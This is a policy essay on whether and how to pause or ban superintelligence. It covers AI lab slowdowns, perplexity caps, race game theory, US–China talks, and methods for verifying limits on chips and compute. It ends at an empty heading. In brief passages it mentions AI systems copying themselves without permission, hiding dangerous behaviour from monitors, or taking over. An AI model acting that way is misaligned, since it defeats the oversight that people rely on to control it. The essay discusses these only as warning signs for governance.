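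Anthropic has begun with measures short of a ban. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment. Anthropic also moved the start of its next big training run from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

A simple model shows what a waiting period can and cannot do. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability of the best model in use, and that capability would double every four months without a wait. If researchers must always use the model from two months earlier, capability grows at a rate *r* that satisfies

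*r* = *k*e^(−2*r*),

where *k* is the original monthly growth rate, about 0.173. The solution is about 0.133, so capability now doubles every 5.2 months. An eightfold gain takes almost 16 months instead of 12. The wait slows the feedback loop, but growth is still exponential.

More detailed models give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is much shorter, although the agency could extend the wait and his other measures might add to the delay.

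OpenAI has proposed limits instead of a waiting period. In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki asked developers to agree on levels that they would not pass until they could monitor and understand AI better. He suggested *perplexity* as one measure of progress. To calculate its logarithm, researchers run a model through *N* tokens of text or code it hasn't seen and take

−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*,

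where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published scores translate into typical probabilities for the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
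| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Very different abilities lie close together on this scale, so a slightly misplaced limit could allow what it was meant to prevent. Pachocki did not say where the limit should be, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling. It adds that companies measure perplexity on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

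On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. A News's account of the proposal includes no figure for the limits and no means of enforcing them.

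Supporters of a ban find all this inadequate. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. His organisation, ControlAI, wants Britain to adopt the bill Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September, which would ban superintelligence domestically and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". It also reports Sanders' advice to brake before a cliff instead of easing off the accelerator. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

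A slowdown of a few months would help somewhat, since researchers could use the time to find faults and strengthen security. Whether that would be enough depends on how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary before the risk becomes very small, far longer than the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, and argues that Chinese companies would also slow down because they learn so much from American models. If so, the United States could slow down alone for a while, but hardly for many years.

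One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states will get ahead. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it does not count against a pause that included those states and that everyone could verify. Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, would like Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

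Outsiders also cannot check voluntary slowdowns. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Both points favour binding rules over promises, but those rules could require either a slower pace or a ban.

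### Why a later ban would be harder

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol shows what can happen when a ban is judged premature. American officials investigated it in the 1920s after workers who made the additive died of poisoning. In 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for banning its sale and asked for more research. Companies around the world then built cars, refineries and petrol stations for leaded petrol. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and the last country to sell it, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

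Advocates of an early ban on superintelligence think the spread of hardware and knowledge would make a later ban harder to enforce. Every year, more powerful chips are installed in more places, and better methods let developers do more with each chip. Discoveries are even harder to withdraw than chips. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A ban after that point would have to suppress a method that several governments already had, rather than prevent something nobody had yet done. Political resistance also grows. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a ban would reduce the savings of many people who previously had no stake in the company.

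Early rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it gave engineers little reason to design quieter supersonic aircraft, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. This favours a moratorium, with an expiry date or regular renewal votes, over a permanent ban. It also favours waiting over building superintelligence, if losing control of it would be irreversible.

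### Could a pause lead to a sudden jump?

A pause on training might allow unused computing power to build up, a problem AI researchers call *overhang*. Suppose a treaty forbids large training runs for three years but factories keep making chips. In ronbodkin's model, computing power grows about 2.8 times a year, so it would be 22 times larger after three years. If methods also improve threefold a year, developers would get 27 times as much from each calculation. The first run after the pause could then be equivalent to one with almost 600 times the computing power of the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in smaller steps and might have noticed problems along the way.

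That figure is an upper limit. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still need many to run existing models. Researchers would also improve their methods more slowly without large experiments. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level by the same date, if not earlier. An overhang can therefore cancel the delay that a pause was meant to bring, but it doesn't by itself make superintelligence arrive sooner than it would have without a pause. The added danger is that the intermediate steps would be lost, and that the least careful developer might be the one to make the large jump.

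The risk that a pause will only store up progress is greatest when it covers training but not research. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the later training run benefits from it. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Even so, a long moratorium on training alone might achieve little.

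Treaty drafters can reduce the danger by limiting chip production and some research as well as training, and by lifting the ban gradually. Six threefold increases, with safety tests after each, would cover the 600-fold jump. But a gradual increase is possible only if the ban ends in an orderly way. If it collapsed during a war or a diplomatic crisis, every country with idle chips would have a reason to use them at once.

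### A treaty that takes effect on a warning sign

States could prepare for a ban without imposing it immediately. They could negotiate the definitions, inspections and penalties in advance, and agree that the ban will start when certain signs appear. Governments would then not have to begin negotiating during an emergency if superintelligence is close, and a ban that had not yet taken effect would do little harm if it is decades away.

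Companies and researchers have suggested several possible signs, though mostly as limits for developers rather than triggers for a treaty. Pachocki combines a common measure of capability with a test of whether monitoring has kept up. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines pointed to behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission.

Other proposals concern AI's role in AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement could serve as a sign. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. His *Being Against Handoverism* describes Apollo Research's proposal that companies report to the government how much of the research loop they have automated.

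Tracking research speed gives warning before a dangerous system exists, but the speed is hard to measure, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows. If the treaty set its trigger at a doubling of the earlier pace, one government could read METR's report as proof that the ban had begun, and another as proof that it had not. Signs of dangerous behaviour are easier to recognise, but they might come too late, or a capable system might conceal them.

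The drafters would also have to decide what happens when governments disagree about a sign. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a useful procedure for this, known as snapback. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a single veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could likewise have the ban start unless members voted against it, but that would not force a powerful state to comply.

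Some people think the time for preparing has already passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones describes such short timelines as outliers, even among people who worry about extinction. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. If he and Christiano are right about the timelines, the conditions for a sensible trigger would be met almost as soon as states had signed.

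Evidence would remain a problem even on a slower timetable. METR published its conclusion about Anthropic without the most important data. A government that had to halt its own companies because of such a report would want to see those data, so the treaty would need to require companies to disclose them long before it halted any development.

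## Would rival states agree to a ban and keep to it?

Even a well-timed ban needs the consent of competing states. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute raised this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence in the month it appeared. As Roussel and colleagues quote him, a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In September 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the same objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, adding that an American ban would not remove the underlying risks because other countries could still build the technology (ITIF 2026).

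Critics of a treaty warn against one state stopping alone, but they also argue that even a ban both sides wanted would fail, because each state gains by racing whatever the other does.

### When racing pays

Whether they are right depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Suppose two equally strong states can each race to superintelligence or pause until it is safe. The first to build it gains 1 and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. If anyone races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which nobody wins and each state loses *C*.

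If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, *C* is 1, and a state can expect these average results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | −0.065 |
| **Race** | 0.615 | 0.275 |

Racing gives the better result in both columns, so both states race and get 0.275 each, although they would have had 0.5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who both confess even though both would do better if both kept quiet.

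If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the results change:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | −0.365 |
| **Race** | 0.315 | −0.025 |

A state now does best by copying its rival. If both pause, neither has a reason to race, but if either expects the other to race, both will. In this situation, called a *trust dilemma*, the obstacle to an agreement is each state's fear that the other will cheat, since neither wants to cheat a rival that complies.

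The change comes at the point where racing alone is worth no more than pausing together:

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.5,

which gives a *C* of about 1.8. So the race objection is right about a government that puts the risk at 15% and thinks losing control would be less than 1.8 times as bad as winning would be good. It is wrong about one that thinks losing control would be much worse than that.

### A fuller model

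Roussel and colleagues build a more detailed version of this game with four variables. The *capability gap*, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is again how much worse uncontrolled superintelligence would be than a safe win. σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

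The 15% estimate of the risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys, including those by AI Impacts. These surveys did not ask about a race between two states.

The leader's chance of winning, if both states make the same choice, is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, racing alone raises an even chance of winning to 82%. A racer causes a catastrophe only if it wins, unlike in the simple game above.

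Now suppose that the rival pauses. A state that also pauses can expect

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*),

because it gets 1 if it wins and 1 − *W* if it loses. If it races instead, its chance of winning rises to a higher figure, *P*ᴿ, and it can expect

*P*ᴿ(0.85 − 0.15*C*) + (1 − *P*ᴿ)(1 − *W*).

Pausing is at least as good as racing when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.59. A second formula, for a state whose rival is already racing, implies that the state should pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. This threshold is higher because pausing alone makes defeat almost certain and lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

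These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In *preemption*, both states race. In *trust*, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects. In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake. In *safe harmony*, both pause. The table uses their formulas to show which values of *C* produce each outcome for three sizes of lead.

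| Outcome | Equal rivals | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Safe harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

When one state leads, the state behind is harder to persuade. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gives up little by being careful, while the state behind can win only by taking risks. But a large lead also removes the problem of trust. Once *C* is above 3.6, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will pause whatever its rival does, and the rival then does best to pause too.

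Two other changes make a moratorium easier. If the loser receives 30% of the winner's gains, for instance through trade and shared medicine, the threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.59 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because a state that is unsure whether anyone can win has less reason to gamble.

### Weaknesses of the model

The model makes pausing look too attractive. In it, a state that pauses runs no risk and can still win. This assumes that the pause solves the safety problem and that somebody then builds superintelligence. But nobody would win under a long ban, and some of the risk would remain under a short one. A government that felt sure of winning would give up much more by pausing than it does in the model.

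The results also depend heavily on the 15% risk estimate. Suppose a government thinks that racing carries a 5% risk but would still give it an 82% chance of beating a rival that paused. Its threshold rises from 1.59 to about 6.8. If it puts the risk at 1%, the threshold is about 38. Someone who equates the catastrophe with human extinction might still put *C* above 38, since nobody would survive to benefit from a geopolitical victory. But leaders have taken great risks for lesser aims. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even", and he went ahead with the blockade.

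Whether states agree to a ban and keep to it depends on the risk their leaders perceive, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that concern is growing, and cite the 2023 open letter, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, the new AI safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, which shows how easily this trend can be reversed.

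Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries would make a moratorium less feasible. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although presidents face elections and ministries disagree. They leave out verification, so a state in their model always knows whether its rival has paused.

### Why a state might sign and later leave

In a trust dilemma, a treaty can remove much of each state's fear of being the only one to stop. It can be written to take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it, so that neither has to go first, and to let either withdraw if the other cheats.

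Keeping to a ban is harder than agreeing to one. States usually have reason not to cheat because the other side can retaliate later. A country that breaks a trade agreement this year, for example, may face tariffs next year. But a state that secretly built superintelligence and kept control of it might become too powerful for anyone to punish. Other states would therefore have to detect the cheating and retaliate while the work was still under way.

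The temptation to leave a moratorium may also grow while it lasts. Roussel and colleagues suggest that in a race with many moves, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its opponent. As researchers came closer to a safe design, each government would have more reason to leave early and finish first. A treaty could reduce this danger by settling in advance who would share the benefits, which would in effect lower *W*.

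A state that is behind when it signs a treaty may come to resent the terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the British or American total. The treaty held back an expensive arms race for more than a decade, but Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A freeze on AI would similarly fix China in second place, unless the limit were low enough that the American lead no longer mattered.

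### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to restrain one another even if they sign no agreement. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals even if it keeps control of the system, because it may then be able to dominate them. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, and they have the means to do so, from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. Since each government knows that the others could do this, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that none will dare to race for superintelligence. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

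The threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing even if an attack were not certain. In the first table, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.615, compared with 0.5 if it pauses. If an attack would leave it with nothing, a 19% chance of one is enough to make pausing the better choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this deterrence already exists. That is hard to believe, because American companies have kept openly trying to build superintelligence since the claim was published, and no government appears to have attacked a data centre to stop them. Either rivals do not yet take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, or they fear retaliation more.

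Critics doubt that the threat of mutual sabotage could work as nuclear deterrence does. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that spies can count chips and data centres but might miss an advance that came from a better method. States might also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and start a war over it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also thought mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, because a nuclear missile would clearly devastate a city, whereas hacking a training run may delay a company by only a few weeks.

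Attacks on nuclear programmes give the critics some support. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Both attacks targeted countries much weaker than the United States or China.

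Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence would need care, and recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside the centres. Governments could hardly arrange that access without negotiating, and a treaty would need it too. Deterrence is therefore more useful as a reason for rivals to reach an agreement than as a replacement for one.

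### What Washington and Beijing have done

Trump has mostly spoken as if he were playing the first game. In September 2026 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would not allow anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for all AI. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good" but reports him saying it has some bad elements that need careful management.

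On the same day, he told NBC that he and President Xi Jinping thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when asked what that meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition". His statements are consistent only if the guardrails are very light, and a ban would not be a light restriction.

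Xi sounds closer to the advocates of a ban. In Shenzhen he said that China and the United States should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state-run Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September. But Xi stated this aim without attaching a limit on capability or computing. A country that is behind in a race also has an interest in asking the one ahead to slow down. His sincerity would be easier to judge if China offered to accept inspections of its data centres.

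It is also doubtful that China is in the race Pethokoukis described. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China appears to be in "a different AI race". He said American companies want the most capable system, whatever it takes, and hope it will improve itself and give them a runaway advantage. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 instead concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI.

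Spending figures also suggest that China cares less about reaching superintelligence first. Alibaba's $53 billion is spread over three years, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares it with about $80 billion that Microsoft invested in 2025 alone. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, talk about matching human intelligence, and American export controls may be holding their spending down. If China does care less about being first, it would give up less under a ban and might be easier to persuade. The United States would also risk less by stopping first, but only while China's priorities stayed the same.

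### What the two governments' talks produced

In September, China and the United States held the first official exchange on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

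The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out modest aims for it on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them, but did not mention slowing down. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they announced no major breakthrough. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Besides the undefined guardrails, the main result was the unwritten understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition".

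In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's AI industry while he led the talks on AI safety. Chinese officials could easily see this as an attempt to win the race, and in a trust dilemma that impression makes a mutual pause less likely.

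Small steps can still lead to larger ones. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a crisis hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had recently come through the Cuban missile crisis, and both leaders already wanted a test ban, whereas Trump does not want a ban on superintelligence.

Other governments are more open to restraint. The leaders who called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September cannot bind the United States or China, but a few of them have some leverage. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A coalition that included these suppliers could slow both rivals, though it would have to withstand heavy pressure from both.

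### Congress and public opinion

The Sanders–Casar bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, which might help the bill get a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The bill will also lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A treaty would face a similar obstacle, because two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, and only a president can ratify it.

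American voters seem more cautious than their president, although the polls measure different things. The most relevant is the Future of Life Institute's, in which 64% wanted superintelligence to wait. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this finding, but that poll dates from May 2023, more than two years earlier, and found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, which someone can believe and still oppose a ban. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and report that about 60% supported a six-month pause.

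In a 2025 Gallup survey, which came closer to posing a trade-off, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But rules on data security are much less restrictive than a prohibition, and none of these questions was about whether the United States should stop if China did not.

Public support for a ban on advanced AI could fall if people thought rival states might secretly break it. In the early 1980s, large majorities of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviets might be able to cheat without anyone noticing.

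## Could cheating be detected and stopped?

Building advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Most plans for checking compliance with a ban therefore start with the chips. In the most detailed plan, by Scher and colleagues, governments would find existing chips, track new ones, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored buildings, check what they are used for, and monitor researchers.

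In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better methods reduce the computing that a violation requires. They add that drafters have thought less about this search than about monitoring chips whose location is known.

### Finding the chips that already exist

A single H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use as much power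 as a large data centre, to check that nobody had secretly converted one.

A determined state might hide a large site anyway. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 megawatts, so a government could perhaps power a secret data centre without using the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put one on the seabed. Cooling would be easy and a cable could carry the power, but large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours. Satellites could also watch the shipyards and track the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships. The paper concludes that a cheating state would more likely build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

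Small sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find groups of 1,000 chips, and expect it to be quite difficult to find groups of fewer than 100. Investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests using documents from suppliers of other data centre parts and checking the designs of declared buildings for hidden rooms.

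Public records alone leave large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has no power to demand answers, so governments should be able to do much better.

The agreement's timetable starts with the largest sites. Governments would monitor groups of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, and would take up to two years to find the rest. But the treaty text gives each state only 120 days to bring in every group above the 16-chip limit. If the timetable is realistic, most states would breach the treaty within months without cheating.

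### Tracking new chips

New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using ASML's machines, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make nearly all the processors for AI chips. Inspectors could record every chip that left those factories and track it to a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production.

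This step depends more on getting permission than on inventing new technology. The main gap is China's growing domestic chip industry, which Beijing would have to open to foreign inspectors.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, outside monitored sites. In practice an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its maximum. To reach the strict limit on training, 16 of them would need

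10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. The estimates of two years and one week by Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with shorter numbers, which doubles their speed. On either assumption, the owner of 16 chips could easily train a medium-sized model without approval but would have to wait years for a forbidden one.

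Occasional inspections would not be enough at a large site because, by the same calculation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Owners could still use monitored chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running does, so slow cables between groups of chips would hinder training without much affecting ordinary use. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work on other machines and compare the results.

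Researchers have made some progress on automatic checks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has hidden among ordinary use, in most cases within a day. The result covers training in which the chips work in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared workloads using the current flowing into the chip, with measurements from a single type of Nvidia chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster, without requiring rival states to trust the same processor. No government has yet tried to defeat these methods, because no treaty uses them.

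Monitors built into the chips could report in more detail, but today's chips are not secure enough against a state that owns them and can take them apart. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress.

Until better methods exist, the agreement would rely on inspectors who stay on site and on switching off any chips they could not check. Anyone can verify that a chip without electricity is not training a model, but businesses and the public would lose the services the switched-off chips had provided.

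### Watching the researchers

American and Chinese officials would enforce the restrictions on research by interviewing scientists, following where they work and placing auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so agencies could keep track of many of the most important staff.

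A small secret team would still be hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only conspicuous inputs and it needs relatively few of them. Scher called this part of the plan "one of our big question marks".

He also assumed that people would be doing most of the research. That is already becoming less true if METR is right in guessing that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Interviews cannot reveal what a model worked on overnight. Inspectors would have to know what people used existing models for, which would require reading much more private information than a power meter collects.

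| Step | Possible today | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Spotting sites above about 10,000 H100s | A reliable way to find sites below 1,000 |
| Track new chips | Watching a few factories and suppliers | Access to the factories, including China's |
| Gather chips in monitored sites | Registers, cameras, seals and inspectors | Room for the chips from many small sites |
| Check what chips do | Inspectors on site; switching chips off | Automatic monitors that rival states both trust |
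| Police research | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | A way to detect small teams, or research done by AI |

### Ways around the limits

A developer could spread one training run over many sites, each small enough to escape registration. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated this with ordinary internet connections and a two-year deadline, and estimated that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

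The agreement would forbid such a run, since it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but someone would still have to detect it. The cheapest run should worry governments least, since the freely available DeepSeek-R1 already took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger runs become expensive and inefficient. Rahman calculates that the $3.8 billion run would need more than 4,700 sites and produce a model only about as good as one from a normal run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hiding thousands of sites and their staff for two years would be difficult.

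Rahman recommends chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, checks on companies' accounts, and a limit on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. The agreement already contains a memory limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheat might disguise it, and that governments could lower the 16-chip limit, which would require more intrusive tracking.

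Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts that any of this can work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports his argument that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's computers. His argument goes too far for now, because a treaty only has to stop the largest training runs, but it would become a good one if small runs became dangerous.

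Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite American export controls. Sales records would not lead inspectors to these chips. The Chinese government could find many of them if it chose to, but they would also be the obvious chips to use if it wanted to cheat.

**Chips not made for AI.** Graphics cards for video games can also train models. About 100 of the best cards from 2022 match the speed of 16 H100s, but they have slower connections and are harder to use together. Until 2022, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum filled warehouses with such cards. The agreement would cover hardware adapted for AI, but Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis, so their fairly hopeful view of tracking does not apply to these cards.

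**Better methods.** If training methods improved threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, in five years a 10-megawatt site could do the work of a 100-megawatt site today. The agreement would therefore restrict research on both training methods and chips. The rest of the scheme depends on these restrictions, which are the hardest to check because satellites can't detect new ideas.

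### What happened under earlier treaties

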